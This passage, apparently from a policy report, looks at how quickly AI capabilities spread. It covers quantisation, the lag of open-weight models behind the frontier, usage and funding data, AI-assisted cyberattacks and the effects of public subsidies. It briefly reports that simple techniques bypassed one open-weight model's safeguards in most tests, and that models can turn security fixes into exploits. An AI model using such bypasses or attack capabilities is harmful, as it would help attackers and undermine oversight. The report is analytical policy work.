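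Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has found similar or shorter lags. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that in April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium setting. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, though medium was not its strongest setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some small models, even with reasoning switched off, could match frontier reasoning models from less than a year earlier.

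By August, Qwen3.8 27B had reached 52 on the same company's index. Willison (2026) notes that this equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen3.8 27B just fits on a 24 GB card. Epoch AI's warning about benchmarks applies strongly to the comparison with GLM-5.2, which is nearly 28 times as large. Still, none of the later results suggests that home computers are falling further behind. Open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by less, but the largest of them need a server. Epoch AI put their average lag at about four months in early 2026.

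### What this means for oversight

Quantisation does not change a model's training compute, so the developer has the same duties under EU law whether people run the model at 16 bits or 4. Someone who quantises a finished model does almost no training, so they do not become a provider.

Quantisation affects where people can run a model. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model needs a data-centre chip or several gaming cards, so many people would rent the chip or pay for a hosted service. At four bits, the same model runs on one gaming card, where neither a cloud company nor a model provider can observe it.

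For now, the largest models need more memory than most people's hardware has. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) distinguishes between the date when a developer releases the weights and the date when a particular person can use them, which for a model like Kimi K3 also depends on access to suitable hardware. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will have to rent a server or pay a company that hosts it, so the memory requirement keeps some of its users visible, although no law set it for that purpose.

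A well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency can already buy or rent a server to run Kimi K3. Quantisation makes more difference to people with one graphics card, including hobbyists, clinics, small security teams and less organised criminals. If defenders are short of hardware and serious attackers are not, quantisation could help defenders more.

Governments fund some work on compression and cheaper chips, but good quantisation software is already free, and there is not much left to gain from using fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the memory a model needs to a quarter, while going from four to three saves only a quarter of what remains and loses much more accuracy. Any further spread to home computers will have to come mainly from better small models and from machines with more memory.

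## Open-weight models: how capable and how widely used

On general tests, the best open-weight models in December 2026 perform about as well as the best closed models did three months earlier. They are further behind in hacking and on tests with secret questions. Their use is much harder to measure than their capability, because people who run a model privately leave few records.

### How far behind the frontier they are

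Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI measured it at three months and 7 points.

An average is safer here than a single comparison because individual scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which also includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

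The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that matched or beat its score. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the index's scale stays the same over time. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the first closed model to reach its score.

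Hacking ability matters more for oversight than a general capability score, and two public bodies have measured it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

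CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but rated it well below the strongest closed American models. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts that model six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

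A 2026 comparison of 17 tests found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. For each test, the comparison counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart.

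Other measurements fall within the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind in June on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of tasks AI models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. In Epoch AI's September test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

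| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average | 3 |
| Comparison of 17 tests | 2026 | Public questions | 4–6 |
| Comparison of 17 tests | 2026 | Private questions | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General index, best model | 3.4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
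| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index, best model | 3 |

### Why the figures differ

Timing explains part of the difference. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A figure from the day of a release will therefore be lower than an average over several months.

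The choice of questions probably matters more. If open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, or let more of the questions into the training data, those tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Two problems with the private tests could exaggerate the lag, though. Some testers send their questions to hosting companies that promise not to keep them, and a company that sets up a model badly can lower the model's score. OpenAI has also had access to some questions from one of the private mathematics tests, which could have helped its models reach a given score sooner. The true lag for unfamiliar problems may be somewhat below eight to ten months, but it is very unlikely to be as low as three.

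The two hacking estimates also cover different periods. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the same index, though it is only three months behind on another index.

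Mozilla's estimate can be converted into the length of tasks. The non-profit evaluator METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of roughly 12 hours, so an open-weight model 4.4 months behind would manage about seven. Mozilla found that task length doubles faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is doubtful, because in the comparison of 17 tests the lag has grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

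All these figures compare released models, and companies may have stronger ones in private. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models have already reached frontier performance, but none of the measurements supports that. They do support the narrower claim that someone with a fixed task usually waits less than a year for a free model that can do it.

Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 is already highly capable at some tasks. Epoch AI reported in October that it could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly US$1,000 each. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's abilities to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected defenders. In the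 paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's result also points to a serious capability.

### Downloads and derivative models

Shayne Longpre and others analysed download records up to August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. The records covered 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. In the final year of the data, Chinese companies accounted for about 17% of downloads of new models and American companies for just under 16%. Much of the rest came from models released by independent developers and community groups, including many who compress or adapt other people's models.

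Individual companies have published larger totals. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. In September 2025, Alibaba reported more than 600 million downloads of its Qwen models and more than 170,000 derivative models, which other people had made by modifying Qwen.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. An automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts, so one developer can account for thousands of downloads. But a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people. Hugging Face also can't count copies that people get from other sites or pass on to colleagues.

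Derivative models are better evidence that someone has worked with a model, since making one takes some effort, but many are only compressed copies, and others are experiments that nobody else uses. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data will usually keep the result private, as will a criminal group, so the total omits these models.

### Paid traffic and surveys of companies

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, can measure use directly. In December 2025 it published a study of 100 trillion tokens with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of traffic over the year and approached 30% in some weeks. More than half of the open-weight traffic was role-play and similar creative writing, with programming second.

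Large companies showed a different pattern. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models handled 11% of business use of language models in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it benefits when closed models succeed. Still, its estimate and the OpenRouter figure can both be right, because developers use OpenRouter to compare and switch models, while a bank is more likely to sign a contract with one provider. Neither figure includes people who run models on their own machines.

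A 2025 Linux Foundation report, which Meta commissioned, found that 89% of organisations using AI used some open-source AI, and that small businesses did so more often than large ones. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey, Mozilla and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, more than half of about 700 technology leaders and developers said they used open-source AI.

These numbers are weak evidence about private use of capable models. "Open-source AI" in such surveys includes programming tools as well as models, so a company that reaches GPT-5 through a free software library could report using open-source AI. The surveys also don't distinguish companies that run a model themselves from those that rent access to it. Researchers could learn more by asking small firms which model they use, whose computers it runs on, and how often they use it.

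Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, says adoption is highly concentrated in a few open-weight models. Lambert says many people, himself included, still pay for the most capable closed model because each new one can do valuable tasks that earlier ones couldn't. Once an open-weight model can do a task, the cost drops sharply, so Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain most in repetitive automated work.

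In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost US$0.28 per task at advertised prices and Claude Opus 4.5 cost US$12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost US$6.12, compared with US$15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Use through a host and use in private

Most of the measured traffic goes through hosting companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering the chip and AI industries, reported in August 2026 that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, Fireworks would process all the text in the OpenRouter study in two and a half days.

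A host receives its customers' requests but may not look at them. Some hosts attract customers by promising not to keep their data. Such a host can block a request as it arrives, but it has no record to search after an attack. The original developer may see none of the requests, since an American host can serve a Chinese model without sending them to the company that trained it.

Private use of open-weight models can only be measured indirectly. The best count remains the SentinelLABS scan that found 175,108 computers running Ollama with an open connection to the internet. About 23,000 of them were online almost all the time and accounted for most of the observed activity. Nearly half could connect a model to outside tools. The most common models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

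The total depends heavily on how researchers search. Cisco's security team found only about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in a quick search in September 2025, and about a fifth of those had a model ready to use. SentinelLABS scanned for months and also found machines that were only occasionally online. But home internet addresses change, so a long scan may count one machine several times. Both searches missed every machine behind a working firewall.

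Suppose each of the 175,108 computers generated 50 tokens a second without stopping:

175,108 × 50 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10¹¹ tokens a day

That is 0.76 trillion, or about 2% of Fireworks' daily total. The comparison is rough, since the Fireworks figure probably includes the text its models read, which they process much faster than they write, and the scan missed an unknown number of private machines. But most home computers are idle for much of the day. By volume, people probably use open-weight models far more through hosts than privately. Private use still matters for security, because a serious attack may need only a tiny share of this traffic.

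### Who made the leading models, and who paid

Private companies made nearly all the leading open-weight models. Grogan traces DeepSeek to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, Qwen to Alibaba, and GLM to Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot's early money came from technology companies and venture capital, with Alibaba among its largest investors. In the United States, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models at their own expense.

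The table compares five of these companies' models with Apertus, the Swiss public model. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except the one for Apertus, which is based on the rule of thumb.

| Model | Developer | Main sources of money | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Hedge fund | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | Private investors and state-owned funds | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
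| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | The company's own revenue | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Private investors and revenue | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Private investors | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss federal universities | Public money | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Zhipu is the clearest case of public money behind a leading model. Epoch AI lists Tsinghua, a public university, as co-developer of GLM-4.6. In 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai took part in Zhipu funding rounds worth about 2.8 billion yuan (US$390 million), compared with the roughly 2.2 billion yuan the company spent on research and development in 2024. Zhipu later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the open-weight models that have done best in tests of hacking.

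The state-owned funds bought shares and may make a profit, and their money supported the whole company alongside money from private investors such as Alibaba and Tencent. Their investment therefore differs from ARIA's and SPRIND's subsidies for efficient AI. Even so, a government that invests in a developer of open-weight models helps pay for models that anyone abroad can download.

The other Chinese companies may have had less visible help, such as compute vouchers from cities, but no public record links a particular subsidy to DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.5. The French public investment bank Bpifrance owns part of Mistral, whose open-weight models have lately been noticeably less capable than the Chinese ones.

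By these estimates, all six models in the table took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That puts them below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, unless training stages missing from the estimates add a great deal of compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, less than two points lower. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An open-weight model can thus nearly match a closed one without crossing the threshold itself.

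Newer open-weight models are probably above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba had already used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The EU can ask Moonshot to assess the risks if the model is above the threshold. In the United States, the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly do not yet cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

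### How publicly funded models compare

Apertus was trained with more compute than any of the five company models in the table, but was much less capable. When it was released, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier, but Apertus only roughly matched a Llama model from the year before.

The Swiss team had other aims, including respecting website owners who had refused to let AI companies use their text and supporting more than a thousand languages. The companies concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. They also built mixture-of-experts models, which can train on more text with the same compute than a model like Apertus that uses all its parameters for each token. A larger compute grant alone would not have closed the gap.

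Ai2, which the US National Science Foundation now supports, has come closer. Its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, released in November 2025 with 32 billion parameters, nearly matched an Alibaba model of the same size released that April. Ai2 also has private funding, originally from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, so its results can't be credited to government support alone.

In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon, which for a time had the highest score on Hugging Face's ranking of open models. Its largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb. Models from Meta and then from the Chinese companies overtook Falcon.

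Use follows a similar pattern. None of the three most common model families in the SentinelLABS scan came from a publicly funded project. Download counts may understate how much Ai2 and the Swiss universities have influenced other researchers, who can study their models' training data and code. But for someone who only wants a capable model to run in private, companies have nearly always offered a better one.

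### Evidence of misuse

The strongest recent evidence is the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin reports that the attackers combined cheap open models or resold access with software made for authorised security testing. The attacks affected organisations in several sectors. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some suffered downtime, and that in other cases attackers gained a foothold inside the network.

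The NCSC found that the agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper than people, but their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also easy to detect, though the agency thinks future versions may be stealthier.

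Access to a cheap model therefore seems to have increased the number of attacks more than their difficulty. The access effect causes harm here because an organisation that might have left a forgotten password exposed for years without trouble can now expect someone to find it within minutes.

The timing of the rise is less certain than the headline suggests. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC described its marked rise since September. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different things and incidents are often reported late. The NCSC has not published a count that would settle the matter.

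Evidence from areas other than hacking is older but more direct. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images online, found nearly 3,000 criminal AI-generated images on one forum. It reported that offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them. The image models they used need much less computing power than a leading language model.

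### Identifying the model behind an attack

The NCSC does not specify how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resold access. The difference matters for policy because closing accounts works only against resold access.

A victim's records are usually not enough to identify which model the attackers used. They show which machines connected to the network and what the attackers did there, but the model ran somewhere else, and the same testing software can work with many models. An attacker can also use an expensive closed model for planning and a free one for the repetitive work.

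In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, hosted by Hugging Face. The investigators could identify the model because the malware contained its name. They linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. Although the model was open-weight, it was running on a company's servers, so the company could in principle have seen the requests and blocked them.

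Providers of closed models can identify misuse much more reliably than developers of open-weight models because they have the conversations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and said it had closed the accounts. No company could have written such a report if the group had run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on its own server. Published cases therefore overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models, and nobody can estimate by how much from the cases alone.

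## How much sooner public money makes capabilities spread

No published study seems to have measured how much sooner an AI capability spread because of a public subsidy. Such a study would need a comparison group of developers who could not benefit from the subsidy, but there is no such group when a subsidized method is published, because it becomes available to everyone at once.

The closest evidence comes from a patent study, *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues. It followed inventors in 42 countries before and after each government's first national AI policy, and compared them with inventors in countries that had no policy yet. After a policy began, the share of an inventor's AI patents that closely resembled no other patent from the same year rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11% of the average share. The total number of patents kept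 growing but fell about 9% relative to the comparison group, and other inventors cited the average patent less often. Output began to recover after three years. Public money apparently moved inventors towards riskier work, which would slow ordinary improvements for a while and might produce bigger ones later.

This is only weak evidence about the spread of capabilities. National policies combine grants with scholarships, infrastructure and ethical guidance, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from subsidies. The study treats a 2011 robotics programme as the start of the American policy, long before today's language models. It also misses efficiency methods that universities post online without patenting. Still, the study found that after a policy, a larger share of the citations to a country's AI patents came from abroad, so governments can't expect the results to stay within their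 borders.

### A simple model of the time gained

Without direct evidence, a short calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a capability costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. Someone with a fixed budget B can afford it after t years:

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln r

Now suppose a public programme makes the capability cheaper by a lasting factor of k, on top of the yearly fall. The cost today becomes C ÷ k, and the wait gets shorter by:

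time gained = ln k ÷ ln r

This result doesn't depend on C or B, so public money brings the capability to a student and a company sooner by the same number of months. The student still gets it years after the company does.

| Public gain (k) | Costs fall 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 2-fold | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
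| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1 year | 6.7 months |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

The three rates cover the range of published estimates. The faster AI gets cheaper anyway, the less time a given public gain saves.

The formula also applies to a compute grant, except that k multiplies one recipient's budget. Under its original terms, Canada's fund paid up to two-thirds of a company's cloud bill, so a company that kept its own spending the same could buy up to three times as much computing. If costs fall threefold a year, tripling its computing lets the company afford a given capability one year sooner. Nobody else gains any time unless the company releases its model. If the company does only the work it had already planned and keeps the refund, it gains no time either.

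Suppliers may also keep part of a subsidy. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a subsidy that refunds part of what a business pays for each use of an AI model. The model's developer can offset the benefit by raising its fee or making the model harder to adapt, so a 50% subsidy may reduce the real cost by less than half.

### What makes the gain smaller

The formula assumes that nobody else would have found the same improvement. Suppose a public team publishes a method that halves the cost of training, and a company would have published it three months later. If costs fall threefold a year, the formula gives a gain of 7.6 months. But nobody can gain more than three months, because everyone would have had the method after that. A small developer who still can't afford the capability after those three months gains no time.

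Secrecy has a simpler effect. If the team keeps its method to itself, k is 1 for everyone outside, and they gain nothing.

If only one developer in five uses the method, the average gain falls from 7.6 months to about a month and a half. That average can be misleading for security, because the developers who adopt the method still gain the full 7.6 months, and one of them may be enough to cause harm.

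### Public and private budgets

Private spending on AI is far larger than these subsidies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan about US$740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. The seven public programmes for cheaper AI with known or estimated costs total a little over €400 million, or very roughly half a billion dollars, which the four companies plan to spend about every six hours. Most of the programmes run for several years.

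Public computing costs more, but still far less than the four companies spend. Lloyd told the British Parliament that the government was investing up to £2 billion in public compute until 2030. A US task force proposed US$2.6 billion over six years for a national AI research resource, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). Either sum would cover less than a day and a half of the four companies' spending. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) puts Beijing's compute subsidies at 100 million yuan a year and Shenzhen's at 500 million, which together would cover about an hour of that spending.

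These ratios may understate the importance of public money because they compare different things. Capital spending buys buildings, chips and power equipment, much of it to serve customers. Companies also keep many of their research results secret, and those results don't help outsiders develop the same capabilities sooner.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to separate the progress developers share from the advantages each keeps to itself. Shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers. Differences between developers were much larger. Some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The paper concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

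A published public method would be more valuable if companies were more secretive. If companies shared so little that outsiders' costs fell only 1.5-fold a year, a public method that cut costs another 1.3-fold would save outsiders almost eight months, compared with three months if costs fell threefold a year. A small public programme could in principle help outsiders more than a large private laboratory that publishes nothing.

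That is an extreme case, since companies' methods often don't stay secret for long. Epoch AI notes that several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and that some used several times less training compute. Companies also release a lot of their work. DeepSeek published its methods for handling long texts and for reinforcement learning, and its open-weight models spread as freely as anything a university releases. A fairer comparison would list the methods in widely used open-weight models and record who paid for each one.

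### What research grants add in other industries

Economists have better evidence on a related question, whether public research money adds to private work or replaces it. The most useful studies use funders' rankings of applicants.

The US Department of Energy gives small companies research grants through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. On average, 11 companies apply and fewer than two win. A company that only just wins should be much like one that only just loses, so a later difference between them probably comes from the grant. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study competitions held between 1995 and 2013, which attracted over 4,500 companies.

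A first-stage grant of up to US$150,000 raised a company's later patents, weighted by citations from other patents, by about 250%. It also raised revenue by 15% and the number of employees by 19%. An earlier version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that a grant increased a company's chance of raising venture capital from 10% to 19%. The grants therefore seem to have let companies start work that private investors were not yet willing to fund, and to have attracted some of those investors afterwards.

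The second-stage grants of up to US$1 million did much less. They doubled citation-weighted patents, a far smaller effect per dollar than that of the first-stage grants, and had no clear effect on revenue or employment. The patent result is also less reliable, because there were too few applicants to compare near-winners with near-losers. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the larger grant, and those who had found venture capital were especially likely not to (NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* describes these results). Each earlier award reduced the effect of a new first-stage grant on patents by 20%.

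If AI companies behave the same way, small awards to young companies add the most. Britain's Rapid Access awards, worth about US$50,000 each at market prices, are fairly similar to the energy grants that worked. Canada's fund requires applicants to have revenue or a large investment round, and companies like that are more likely to have gone ahead without help.

However, this research shows that winners did more, not necessarily that the technology arrived sooner, because a winner may have just beaten a rival to a patent. Research on whole fields of science handles this problem better.

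*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Near the cutoff, chance largely decides whether a field of research gets more or less money than expected, so Azoulay and colleagues compared fields that got more with fields that got less. An extra US$10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. The count includes company patents in related areas that do not build on NIH research, so any private work that the public money displaced would have lowered it. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

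Research also spreads to other companies and countries. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied the energy grants again, using the extra money some states add to measure this spread. For every patent by a company with a grant, other inventors produced three more, and about 40% of the benefit to others went abroad. A government that funds efficient AI to strengthen its own industry should expect that research to spread in a similar way.

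Small companies may benefit most from public research. Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, linked the productivity of listed American companies to changes in federal research funding caused by wars, the space race and other outside events. A 1% increase in a company's exposure to public research raised its productivity by 0.14 to 0.21%, and the effect was larger for smaller companies. A second comparison, based on differences in how lenient patent examiners are, found that public research benefited other companies three times as much as private research did. Even the smaller companies were listed on the stock market, so the result may not hold for start-ups or hobbyists.

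NBER also reports that researchers at 22 American universities published less after losing federal funding, particularly basic and highly cited work, and were twice as likely to become inventors on a patent. One reason was that private funders partly replaced the government and used contracts to keep the results for themselves. Public money seems to make research more open as well as more plentiful.

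The general finding that public research adds something probably applies to AI too, but the size of the effect may differ. Energy start-ups struggle to raise money, while investors have competed to fund AI companies, so public money is more likely to replace private money in AI. Academic researchers are an exception, since few can afford large amounts of computing.

AI also moves faster. A first-stage energy grant pays for about nine months of work. If AI costs fall tenfold a year, a capability becomes 5.6 times cheaper in that time even without the grant, and the recipient's method may be out of date by the time it works. Patent counts and productivity also can't be used to work out how much sooner a technology arrived. An extra 2.7 patents could mean that a treatment arrived anywhere from five days to five years sooner.

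### Evaluations of public computing

No public evaluation of an AI compute programme appears to compare recipients with similar applicants who missed out. Most available figures describe activity. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that about 4,000 people used the £225 million Isambard-AI for around 1,000 projects in its first year. Its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said demand had been "pent up". That suggests some users could not get enough computing elsewhere, but a free supercomputer would attract plenty of users anyway. UKRI scored applicants to its open access call, so it could learn more by comparing those just above and just below the cutoff, as Howell did.

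The most careful evaluation of a British research computer is of ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, which scientists use mainly to simulate materials, fluids and the climate. Herr (2025), in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, estimated £8.30 of benefits for each £1 of public money, with a plausible range from £4.60 to £24.10. About 87% of the benefits come from assumptions about how much academic research helps the wider economy. Other parts of the estimate rely on a survey of users, who have an interest in keeping the machine. The total is therefore a modelled estimate of what public computing might be worth, and does not prove that ARCHER2 caused those benefits.

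The evaluation's comparisons are more useful than its total for benefits. Herr compared the national machine with having no such machine and with keeping the previous one, ARCHER, which would have produced about a third of the benefits. The evaluation also separates research that could have run on a commercial cloud, where the public machine only saved money, from research that would not have happened otherwise. For AI grants, the same distinction would separate recipients who got a capability sooner because of the grant from those who only saved money.

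More computing power does not guarantee better research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Papers that reported more powerful hardware received somewhat more citations, but hardware explained little of the difference between papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found a closer link between an institution's total computing power and its citations, but it also found influential papers from institutions with little computing power. Neither study shows that more computing power leads to more citations, because good researchers may be better at getting chips. Still, both suggest that a compute grant is an unreliable way to produce an important new method.

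### Reasons to expect a large effect

Progress in AI has depended heavily on a few big ideas. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gain they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer alone, a gain of roughly 350-fold for the largest training runs of 2023. If a public programme made one discovery of that size that nobody else would have made, the formula implies that capabilities would spread more than five years sooner, assuming costs fall threefold each year.

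Such a discovery need not be expensive. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a catalogue of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, notes that the Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Many British grants would cover the cost of that today. But the inventors worked at Google, which published the idea without a subsidy. A similar discovery might also, once again, help large training runs most.

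Public funders can also choose subjects that companies neglect, where companies are less likely to erase the gain by making the same discoveries themselves. ARIA says its hardware programme grew out of unconventional work between computing and physics that was hard to support under existing funding and commercial models. Liu and colleagues found in patent data that inventors moved towards more unusual ideas after governments adopted AI policies, which fits this argument. NBER describes similar evidence from the US Air Force. Companies that won grants for ideas they chose themselves produced more original patents and attracted more venture capital, while winners of competitions on narrowly specified topics showed no measurable gain.

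Unusual ideas fail more often, though. Liu and colleagues found that the most novel AI patents were more likely than others both to become breakthroughs and to receive no citations. Investors may have avoided some of ARIA's subjects because they expected them to fail. As more private money goes into AI hardware, these subjects may not stay neglected.

The possible gain from hardware is large enough to matter even if success is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that ARIA's programme has a one-in-20 chance of making AI 1,000 times cheaper. With costs falling threefold a year, success would bring capabilities forward by 6.3 years, so the average gain would be just under four months. That is more than a guaranteed 1.3-fold improvement would bring. Nobody has a good estimate of the real chance of success. For a government worried about dangerous capabilities, the average matters less than the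 small chance of having six fewer years to prepare.

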